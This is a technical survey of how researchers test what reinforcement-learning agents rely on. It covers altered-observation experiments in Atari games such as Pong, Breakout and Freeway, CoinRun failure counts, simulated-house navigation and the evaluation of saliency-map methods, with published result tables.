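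Their simplest example has a robot on a line five metres long, with a wall at one end and a pit of lava at the other. The robot starts at a random point and has to stop three metres from the wall. An ordinary policy reads the robot's position from the sensor and drives it straight to the goal. The policy with the bottleneck drives the robot towards the wall until it hits, then a fixed distance back, so it needs almost no information about where the robot started.

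With accurate sensors, the ordinary policy had a lower average cost than the bottleneck policy, 31.0 compared with 36.2. With strong sensor noise, the ordinary policy's cost rose to 172.4, while the bottleneck policy's rose only to 37.4. The ordinary policy evidently relied on its position reading, even though the bottleneck policy shows that the task can be done almost without one. A researcher who studied only the bottleneck policy would therefore be wrong to assume that the ordinary policy ignores position.

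The same study includes a task with camera images, in which a robot moves along a line to catch a ball. The ball always starts from the same place at the same speed, so it always lands in the same place, and a policy could in principle succeed by working out only the robot's position. With clean images, the robot ended on average 8.5 centimetres from the ball under the ordinary policy and 18.4 centimetres under the bottleneck policy. With heavy image noise, the distances were 187 and 27 centimetres. Few bits were enough for a rough catch in this set-up, but a ball thrown from varying places would require more bits.

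Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, also count the information that a policy can predict for itself. Their agent learns a model m that predicts its next code z from the previous code and action. At each step it pays

log φ(zₜ | sₜ) − log m(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where φ is the encoder, s the observation and a the action. If the model predicts the code well, the two terms nearly cancel and the observation costs almost nothing. In a simulated walking task, which used joint readings instead of images, an agent limited to 0.3 bits per observation reached a return of 3,562. The best alternative method reached 1,978 at the same limit.

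Such an agent can also save bits by changing its behaviour. In a driving simulation, Eysenbach and colleagues found that agents with a tight limit overtook fewer cars and stayed further behind the car in front. They used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, so staying further back saved bits. Their low bitrate shows that cautious driving takes little information, but an agent already trained to overtake might crash if a codec limited it to the same number of bits.

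## Changing one feature at a time

A bitrate curve might show that a Pong agent needs a dozen bits per frame without revealing whether those bits describe the ball or the opponent's paddle. An altered-observation test can separate the two because the researcher names the feature first. To find out whether a frozen policy relies on the opponent's paddle, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the policy on the ordinary screen for enough games to get a reliable average score.
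2. Find the paddle in every frame and paint over it in the background colour before the frame reaches the policy. The opponent keeps playing as usual.
3. Run the policy on the altered frames for the same number of games and compare the scores.
4. Repeat the test with a control, such as erasing a digit of the displayed score instead.

The researcher has to paint over the object in every frame in the stack, because the older frames would otherwise still show where the paddle, for example, was a moment ago. This also requires knowing where the object is. For Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues read object positions from the console's memory. Camera images come with no such record, so the researcher needs an object detector, which will miss some objects.

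### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example in Pong | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Cover the opponent's paddle with a grey patch | The agent uses something under the patch, or reacts to the patch itself |
| Remove | Paint the paddle in the background colour | The agent uses the paddle |
| Move | Draw the ball ten pixels above its true position | The agent uses the ball's position |
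| Recolour | Draw the ball in a darker shade | The agent uses brightness to find the ball |
| Replace the background | Show a film behind the ball and paddles | The agent needs a plain background to pick out the objects |

Removing an object can show that an agent uses it, and moving the object can show how. If a researcher draws the ball in Pong ten pixels too high, an agent that follows the ball should settle its paddle about ten pixels too high as well. The change should make little difference if the agent follows the opponent's paddle instead. The researcher can see the difference in the paddle's position within a few rallies, long before the average score is reliable.

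Recolouring an object may change an agent's input less than it appears to, because many Atari agents receive greyscale images. A common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. Pure red at 255 and pure green at 130 both have a brightness of about 76, so swapping one for the other is obvious to a person but leaves the agent's observation unchanged. Researchers should therefore check how much an alteration changes the image after the agent's preprocessing.

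Replacing the background is the least specific of the five changes. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Atari games with natural video in the background. A frozen policy that failed on such images might have relied on something in the old background, or it might be unable to find a two-pixel ball in front of moving leaves. Testing it with a still photograph or a different plain colour as the background would help separate these explanations.

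### Editing the picture or editing the game

A researcher can edit the picture by changing pixels after the game has drawn them. The rules and the true positions of all objects stay the same, so the policy faces the same task with a different view of it. For example, if the ball moves only in the picture, the paddle still has to meet it at its old position. A researcher can also edit the game's internal state, such as the stored position of the ball, and let the game draw the new screen. This leaves no patches or seams in the image, but it may also change the task, since the ball has actually moved.

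Standard Atari games make the second approach difficult. Tosch (2019) points out that researchers can systematically alter very little about an individual game, and the original source code is not public. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let the researcher place every object. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, kept the original games and overwrote values in the console's memory during play. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

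One of these variations gives Pong a "lazy" opponent. The researchers found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. HackAtari uses it to detect when the ball is travelling towards the agent, and during that time keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value. The opponent therefore stands still until the agent has hit the ball, but each individual frame looks like ordinary Pong.

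Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three classes, according to what they change besides the pixels. The Pong examples below apply their definitions.

| Class | Game state | Concept under study | Example in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Add faint noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Same | Flip the ball and both paddles from top to bottom |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Move the ball close to the agent's paddle to test whether the agent tracks its height |

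Flipping the court keeps the distance between the ball and each paddle, so an agent that relies on those distances should simply swap "up" and "down". The last example is a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modelling for an intervention that also disturbs something the researcher meant to leave alone. Moving the ball towards the agent also leaves less time to return it, so if the agent then moves differently, the cause could be either the ball's height or the shorter time.

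The last two classes depend on the concept under study. A flip preserves the ball's distance from the paddle but changes whether the ball is above or below it. For a researcher who wanted to know whether the agent treats high and low balls alike, the flip would change the feature being studied.

Painting out the opponent's paddle doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it leaves the game state unchanged, as a distortion does, but removes an object from the screen. Atrey and colleagues object to pixel edits in general because such edits produce images the game would never draw. Editing the game avoids this problem but risks changing more than the intended feature (the "fat hand" problem), so the evidence is most convincing when both approaches agree.

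### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The experiments on the opponent's paddle used both approaches. The list-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues compute relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and select actions using a human-readable decision tree. In Pong, the tree based moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball are more than 99 per cent correlated, and the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

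The researchers read the tree and formed a hypothesis about one kind of agent. To test it, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. They ran both the list-based agents and ordinary agents that receive four stacked greyscale frames, all trained only on normal Pong. The performance of both kinds fell to about the level of random play, and that of DQN agents dropped similarly.

Two other explanations are that the invisible opponent makes Pong harder or that the missing paddle makes the image unfamiliar. The first is unlikely, because the researchers' agents with the opponent deleted from their list played well in both versions. Unfamiliar images cannot explain the result with the lazy opponent, because the agent sees ordinary frames throughout that test.

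In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with agents that received different kinds of input. Their method, OCCAM, blacks out everything except the objects before the image reaches the network. Object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace each object with a white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. All the agents in the table trained on normal Pong with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts action probabilities in small steps. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from three trained agents playing ten games each.

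| Input | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale screen | 21.0 | −4.4 | not given |
| Object masks | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of objects | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Six kinds of agent all scored perfectly but had learned to play in very different ways. The agents given a list of objects lost nearly every point unless the opponent moved normally, while those given masks didn't need to see the opponent.

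Agents with binary masks, class masks or planes still lost about ten points against the lazy opponent. They may have used the opponent's paddle a little, so a misplaced paddle could mislead them more than a missing one. Or the lazy opponent may have produced rallies the agents had rarely encountered in training. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could let the opponent play normally but show the agent a motionless paddle instead of the real one. This would give the agent the false cue without changing the rallies.

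The ranking of the masks is less certain than it appears in the table. For binary masks, the 95 per cent interval against the lazy opponent runs from −2 to 20, so the three agents may have learned different strategies. *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper by the same group, reports 8.6 for object masks against the lazy opponent, instead of 20.0, and 7.2 for binary masks. The greyscale agents also did much worse in that paper, at −10.2.

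Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that masking works because convolutional networks are biased towards relations between neighbouring objects, and the ball touches the paddle when it bounces. But their greyscale agents also used a convolutional network. Pong's background is almost plain, so masking removes little, and it remains unclear why it changes the agent's strategy so much.

The training method also affects how much the score drops. Against the lazy opponent, a DQN agent with the ordinary screen saw its score fall from 21.0 to 3.4. The score of an agent trained with C51, a DQN variant that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards, fell from 20.8 to 18.0. With −21 as the floor, score recovery was 0.40 for the PPO agents, 0.58 for DQN and 0.93 for C51. The true floor may be higher, since a lazy opponent could miss more balls no matter which agent it plays. When an alteration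 changes the game, researchers need to remeasure the floor in the altered version, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues did using random agents.

### Recoloured and simplified Atari games

In the recolouring tests, agents with binary masks serve as a useful control. They see white boxes whatever the objects look like, so if their scores hold up in a recoloured game, the game has not become harder. These are scores for PPO agents before and after each change, from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues:

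| Change | Greyscale screen | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one player red, the other blue | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball redder | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 290 → 306 | 324 → 315 | 360 → 347 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 |
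| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 |

The binary-mask agents scored about the same throughout, so the large drops in the other columns come from what the objects looked like. In Boxing, the two fighters are normally white and black, but red and blue are both fairly dark in greyscale, so the agent may no longer have been able to tell which fighter it controlled.

Comparing changes within a game narrows down what the agent relies on. The greyscale agents in Breakout did no worse with red bricks but did far worse when the paddle and ball changed colour. In Amidar, where the player visits every part of a grid while avoiding enemies, the greyscale agents depended on the player's usual shape but not on the enemies'.

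Blüml, Tatai and colleagues concentrate on changes that make a game easier, because a lower score in a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, with three trained agents of each kind and 30 games per agent. Overall, every kind scored significantly lower on the variations, with the smallest drop, 20 per cent, for agents that work from objects and relations.

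In an extreme case, HackAtari stops all the cars in Freeway at the edge of the screen, so the chicken can walk straight across. Yet the PPO agents with the greyscale screen fell from 32 points to 7 and the DQN agents from 27 to 9, while the C51 agents stayed at about 33. An agent that repeated one action earned 21 points in ordinary Freeway, so the PPO and DQN agents would probably have done better without seeing the road. They evidently relied on the moving traffic, perhaps as a signal of when to walk.

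### When the agent has memorised what the image leaves out

OCCAM's masks also remove the background throughout training. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with object masks saw no maze walls, but they averaged 5,880 points, compared with 3,174 for agents that saw the whole screen. Agents therefore don't need to see the maze to score well.

These agents still depended on the first maze. In the group's shorter paper, moving to the second maze cut the scores of agents with object masks from 4,293 points to 405, and those of agents with the full screen from 3,073 to 366. The first maze never changes, so the masked agents could learn its corridors from experience and store them in the network's weights.

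The same effect is clearer in River Raid, in which the player flies a jet along a river. Agents given the full screen and agents given object masks, which omit the river, both scored just under 8,000 points on the usual course. On a straight river of constant width, the full-screen agents averaged 6,689 and the masked agents 2,904. The masked agents had apparently memorised the bends. An image test would have shown that they made no use of the riverbanks, which were not in their observations, even though their play depended on the shape of the river.

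### Counting failures by kind in CoinRun

A single score may not show which part of an agent's play has suffered. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by counting failures by cause. They used CoinRun, a game in which the agent must pass enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, and their trained agent failed about one level in 200.

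The researchers had identified parts of the network that respond to particular objects. They edited the weights to make one version of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. They also ran an altered-observation test, in which the original agent played the game with invisible buzzsaws. Each row below gives the share of 10,000 levels that ended in each kind of collision.

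| Agent and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited: blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited: blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the agent's collisions with them nearly ninetyfold but did not increase any other kind of failure. The agent therefore relied on seeing the buzzsaws to avoid them. If the strange images had disrupted its play in general, other failures would probably have increased too.

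The edits produced similarly specific failures. Making the agent blind to enemies moving left also made it collide more often with enemies moving right, but it may have failed to notice those enemies before they turned around.

The first edit only partly removed the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. It raised collisions with them by about 12 percentage points, compared with 32 when the buzzsaws were invisible. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the one they removed. They needed the comparison with invisible buzzsaws to tell how much of the agent's ability remained.

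Moving the coin reveals a different fault. Koch, Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned a simple substitute for the goal, which ordinary levels would never reveal because running to the end also collects the coin there.

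### Repainting a house

Camera-like images have many more features to change than Atari screens. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a bed or a fridge, in simulated houses. An agent succeeded if it came within 1.5 metres of the object, with the object in view, in at most 200 steps. The researchers trained eight types of agent in each of five houses, five times each, for 200 agents in total.

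They then built copies of each house that differed in one respect, such as lighting or wall and floor materials. They checked in the simulator that each copy had the same reachable floor positions and the same number of goal objects as the original. Each frozen agent started from the same 25 positions in the original house and its copies, so differences in the route could not explain a change in success.

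The table shows success rates as fractions and excludes agents that never learned the original house. The last column is for TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans ahead. It receives images through DINOv2, a network already trained on a large image collection.

| Change | Average of eight types | PPO | TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
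| Small extra objects (clutter) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Lighting | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Sky | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Other objects | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Goal object | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

The PPO agent relied heavily on the appearance of one particular bed or fridge. Replacing the goal object with another of the same type shifted the distribution of colours in the image by about one level out of 255 but lowered the agent's success from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted the distribution by about five levels and made almost no difference to the agent's success. The size of a change to the image is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the agent, as it was for the vanishing Pong ball.

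New surfaces lowered success most on average, but the agents weren't clearly wrong to rely on the original ones. Each agent trained in one house with the goal in a fixed place, so it could learn where the goal was and use the wallpaper or floor to work out its own position. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this. They also repainted each house only once, which gives little evidence about the effect of new wallpaper in general. The results varied widely, with average success falling from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another.

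The separate effects did not add up to the effect of changing everything at once. For PPO, the individual losses summed to 0.94, but the loss with all the changes together was 0.64. For TD-MPC2 without DINOv2, the individual losses summed to 0.34, and the combined loss was 0.45. Adding up the losses from changing one feature at a time can therefore overstate or understate the effect of changing several together.

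### The same change for a human player

The same visual change can measure different things in different players. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed the look of a simple platform game and measured how well people played. One version disguised which parts of the screen a player could walk on or climb. On average, people took 4.7 minutes to finish it, died 10.7 times and passed through 7,031 game states, all significantly more than in the original.

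The altered game kept players from using general knowledge, such as the fact that a ladder is for climbing. They had not trained on the original game, so they had no habits from it to disrupt. Their extra time and deaths therefore measure how much general knowledge normally helps.

A network that starts learning from random weights has no such knowledge. Ladders and disguised ladders are equally meaningless to it at first, so training it on both versions would measure how easily it learns to tell the new shapes apart. Running a frozen policy trained on the original version on the disguised one would test whether the policy relies on the ladders' usual appearance. An equal drop in performance would therefore have a different cause in each of the three players.

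Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used human players to check that their simplified games were no harder than the originals. They recruited 128 people for 15 games, with eight or nine people per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and one variation of it for another 15. The researchers report that people adapted to the variations far better than the agents did.

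This is good evidence that the variations are not harder, which the researchers needed to show for their argument about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that people rely less on appearances than networks do, because people, unlike a frozen policy, can adapt to a new version as they play. Researchers could make a closer comparison by looking only at each person's first moments with the variation, or by letting the agents continue training for a similar amount of play.

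### Interpreting a drop, or the lack of one

A drop in score shows that an agent relies on the changed feature if the drop is larger than chance would explain and nothing else that matters has changed. The strongest of these experiments include controls for the second condition. In Boxing, the binary-mask agents show that the recoloured game is no harder, and in CoinRun, the counts of other failures show that invisible buzzsaws do not disrupt the agent generally. Without such controls, the score may have dropped simply because the image was unfamiliar. Even a well-controlled drop does not show how the network uses the feature. Srivastava and colleagues note that it shows that behaviour depends on the changed factor, but not where in the agent that dependence lies.

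An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the alteration may have been too weak. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields one pixel to the right barely changed the DQN agent's score, from 1,035 to about 1,050. But the agent's preprocessing shrinks the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84, so the shields moved only about half a pixel in its observation. Likewise, one set of new colours in River Raid reduced a DQN agent's score from 8,987 to 7,043, while another reduced it to 221. Someone who tested only the first set would have badly underestimated how much the agent relied on colour. It is therefore better to test several strengths or versions of a change than just one.

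The agent may also have switched to a substitute cue. In one version of Dubey and colleagues' game, the ladders were plain red, but people could still recognise them from how they connected the platforms. Similarly, an agent that can locate the ball either directly or from the opponent's paddle might play just as well when one of them is removed. Removing each alone and then both together would reveal this, because the agent would play badly only when both were missing.

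The agent's actions may also have changed without affecting its score. For example, a Pong agent could react to every change in the displayed score and still win 21 to 0. Only a frame-by-frame comparison of its actions would show that it relies on the digits.

The remaining explanation is that the feature is irrelevant to the agent's decisions. This is plausible for the colour of the bricks in Breakout, because the same agents that ignored a change in it reacted strongly to a change in the colour of the paddle and ball, so the test could detect reliance on colour. However, the result covers only one new brick colour, and it does not show whether the agents use the bricks' positions, which they may need in order to aim.

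## Saliency maps compared with score tests

An altered-observation test starts with a feature the researcher already suspects is important, while a saliency map scores every region of the image. Researchers often use saliency maps to explain what an agent is doing, but maps and score tests measure different things, and experiments comparing them have had mixed results.

### How researchers make a map

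The saliency maps that need the least computation use gradients. For each pixel xᵢ, the researcher computes |∂u/∂xᵢ|, where u is one of the network's outputs, such as the Q-value of an action. A single backward pass gives the values for all pixels. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in brightness, not of losing an object, and Greydanus and colleagues point out that changing an image along the gradient tends to make it less realistic. Guided backpropagation, which Rupprecht and colleagues used to weight pixels in their generator's loss, is a variant of this method.

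Other maps work with whole objects. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that finds objects by template matching, which compares parts of the screen with a stored picture of the object. The method then covers the object and measures how much the Q-values change.

Greydanus and colleagues blur one small region at a time. For the region around pixel (i, j), they build the altered image

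I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A,

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at (i, j) and fades with distance. The saliency of the region is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₖ (uₖ(I) − uₖ(I′))²,

where uₖ is the network's raw output for action k, before the network converts these outputs into probabilities. The researchers repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered images for one frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Their network also estimates future reward, and they draw a second map by using that estimate in place of uₖ.

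### Agents with planted hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents that could read the right move from hint pixels. These agents looked the same as the control agents during play, but their maps were clearly different in all three games tested.

The maps also helped the 31 students. After watching the Breakout videos again with the maps overlaid, 58.1 per cent judged that the control agent had the more robust strategy, up from 35.5 per cent, and 67.7 per cent identified the hint pixels as the main source of information for the agent with genuine hints. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so the second viewing alone may have helped a little, but students cited "the green dots" as their reason for changing their minds.

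Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified a map only in this case, where they had added the hint themselves. This case is also easy, because the hint pixels are separate from the rest of the game and completely determine the right move. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle can provide the same information as the ball, so blurring either one alone may change the agent's output little, and both then look unimportant on the map.

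Maier and colleagues want harder tests with known answers. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that gradients can pass through, and their version exactly reproduces the memory and screens of 64 games. Researchers know every step from joystick input to screen pixel, so they can check a gradient method against the console's actual workings. But the console is not a trained network, so a method that succeeds on it might still fail on an agent.

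### What a map measures

A saliency map covers one decision, while a score test adds up the effects of thousands of decisions. This difference is especially important for agents with memory, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues, whose method blurs only the current frame. As the ball approached their strong Pong agent, the map was bright around the agent's paddle and showed almost nothing around the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats the built-in opponent.

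But blurring the ball in one frame would also have little effect if the agent had been tracking it from earlier frames. Erasing the ball from every frame of a game would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that plays a fixed series of moves should still win, while one that tracks the ball should start to lose.

A map also identifies only a place in the image, so a bright patch around the ball doesn't show whether the agent uses the ball's position, its brightness or its distance from the paddle. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by moving and recolouring the ball, but has to think of them first.

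Saliency also does not show whether a change in output lowers the agent's score. Suppose the raw outputs for three actions are 2.0, 1.5 and 0. Blurring one region changes them to 1.6, 1.7 and 0, which makes the second action the most likely and gives a saliency of ½ × (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.1. Blurring another region adds 1 to all three outputs, which gives a saliency of ½ × 3 = 1.5. This is fifteen times as high, but the agent's behavior does not change, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between the outputs.

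Even a change of action may not lower the score. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that saliency centred entirely on the ball just after the agent had hit a winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the outcome. An agent that could not see the ball at that moment would still win the point.

Saliency maps have a practical advantage in that one recorded game is enough to map every region in every frame, whereas a score test needs many games for each feature.

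### Grading maps by altering the image

Researchers rarely know what an agent really uses, so they grade maps by how the agent responds to further changes in the image. A common method is the *insertion* test, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least salient.
2. Start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in that order, one batch at a time.
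3. After each batch, record the network's output for its original choice.
4. Plot this output against the share of pixels restored, and measure the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the output recovers early and the area is large. Suppose an agent gives its chosen action a probability of 0.2 on the blurred image and 0.9 on the original. The area is about 0.87 if the probability climbs steadily to 0.9 over the first tenth of the pixels and stays there, and 0.55 if it climbs steadily until the last pixel. The *deletion* test starts from the original image and sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero first, so a smaller area is better.

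Both tests give the network unfamiliar images, so the result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the same two methods consistently did best in the deletion test, but their order depended on the replacement.

A more basic test, with *randomised weights*, checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and draw a new map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image, perhaps its edges, more than the agent. A map that passes the test depends on the weights but may still be inaccurate.

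### Five methods on four games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied insertion and randomised-weight tests to DQN agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They used 1,000 game states from each game to compare five ways of making maps:

- *Occlusion sensitivity* covers one square at a time with a plain colour.
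- The blur method is that of Greydanus and colleagues.
- *RISE* hides random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the agent's output when that pixel is visible.
- *LIME* divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to estimate each patch's effect.
- *SARFA* looks for regions that specifically affect the chosen action, not all actions alike.

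Most of the methods passed the randomised-weight test. The blur method's maps, however, depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. The cause was the method's formula, which adds up the changes in all the outputs. Counting only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the output layer, whereas replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. LIME did badly on one of three measures of similarity, probably because it uses the same patches whatever the network's weights are.

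For the insertion test, the researchers started from either a black image or random noise and restored 84 pixels at a time. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way these methods produce maps in the first place. They measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action, which partly reflects how well the game is going. The other was the action's *advantage*, the amount by which its value exceeds the value of the situation in general. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

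| Method | Q-value, from black | Advantage, from black | Q-value, from noise | Advantage, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black squares) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

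Occlusion and SARFA beat the random map when the test started from black but lost to it when the test started from noise. The researchers then changed how the two methods hide pixels, using grey squares for occlusion and blurring for SARFA. In the test from noise, occlusion's area for the Q-value rose from 0.54 to 2.98, and SARFA's area for the advantage rose from −0.74 to 1.12. But in the test from black, both changed methods did about as badly as a random map. A saliency map therefore describes the agent's response to one kind of alteration, much as the result of an altered-observation test can depend on whether the researcher masks an object or removes it.

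Some of the large areas are also suspicious. The researchers divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the full image, so if the area is an average over the steps, 3.08 means that the agent rated partly black screens about three times as highly as the real one. This counts as success in the test, although a good map should bring the output back to its original level, not far above it.

No method did best on every measure. With suitable settings, occlusion usually did best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but LIME did best on most measures in Breakout. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose those that did well in the insertion test, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the weak results.

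The difference between the two outputs also affects conclusions about the displayed score. Huber and colleagues found that the other four methods regularly highlighted the digits, but none of the SARFA maps they examined did. The digits are a good clue to how well the game is going, so they can raise or lower all the Q-values without changing which is largest. In that case the agent's play doesn't rely on the digits, and a score test would correctly find no effect even though most maps highlight them.

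### A network trained to produce maps

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network to produce the maps. Their method, VisionMask, gives each possible action a mask that keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with the background. Training adjusts the masks to meet four conditions:

- The frozen agent still chooses its original action when it receives only the pixels kept for that action.
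- The masks for other actions steer the agent away from that choice.
- The pixels outside a mask leave the agent with no preference between actions.
- Each mask covers only a small part of the image.

The method is *contrastive* because it compares the chosen action with the alternatives. The researchers tested it against five other methods in six games and simulations, using insertion and deletion tests with the probability of the chosen action as the output. They also measured *accuracy*, their name for action agreement, here between the masked and the original images. These are their results for Seaquest, as percentages:

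| Method | Accuracy | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 99.6 | 6.4 | 34.3 |
| Explainer (also a trained network) | 95.3 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| RISE | 92.0 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| LIME | 90.1 | 14.3 | 21.4 |
| SARFA | 44.8 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Blur | 44.6 | 14.4 | 7.9 |

VisionMask did best on all three measures in all six environments, except that RISE had a better deletion result in Super Mario Bros. (18.9 compared with 20.4). In a driving simulation, all six deletion results lay between 19.8 and 20.9, so the test hardly separated the methods.

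The high accuracy should be interpreted cautiously because VisionMask learns to make the agent repeat its action, which is almost exactly what accuracy measures. The same caution applies to the Pong agent's full recovery, where the generator was trained on the agent's own outputs. Zuo and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing highlighted objects from a few frames. In Seaquest, for example, the agent stopped firing when they removed a shark that was following it.

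None of these measures is a game score, and high action agreement does not rule out a large loss of points.

### Claims without experiments

Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour. In all 46 cases, the researchers took bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour.

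Only three of the claims had further experimental support. Two were made by researchers who had altered a game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, they placed an extra pellet next to the agent's usual path. The agent left it there, which suggested that it had memorised its route. The third was Rupprecht and colleagues' claim about oxygen in Seaquest.

Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which feature is salient, what the agent has learned about it and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds. Atrey and colleagues ran such tests in Breakout and Amidar on agents trained by A2C, a method that trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward.

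### The Breakout tunnel

Skilled Breakout agents often make a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces above the wall and destroys many bricks. In one frame, the saliency map was bright at such a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should be bright at a tunnel wherever it appears.

Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, and then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The saliency pattern did not carry over to the new tunnel in either case. The tunnel also became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Its saliency therefore depended heavily on its location.

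The result counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the agent may still aim at a tunnel in the usual place. The experiment measured saliency but not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't show how the agent would have played with the mirrored wall.

### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have learned to use the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways. They recorded the accumulated reward and the saliency of the digits over the first 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 samples.

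All four changes affected the reward to differing degrees, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the digits over time stayed very close to the original. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency, both measured relative to ordinary play.

| Displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
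| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counted down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

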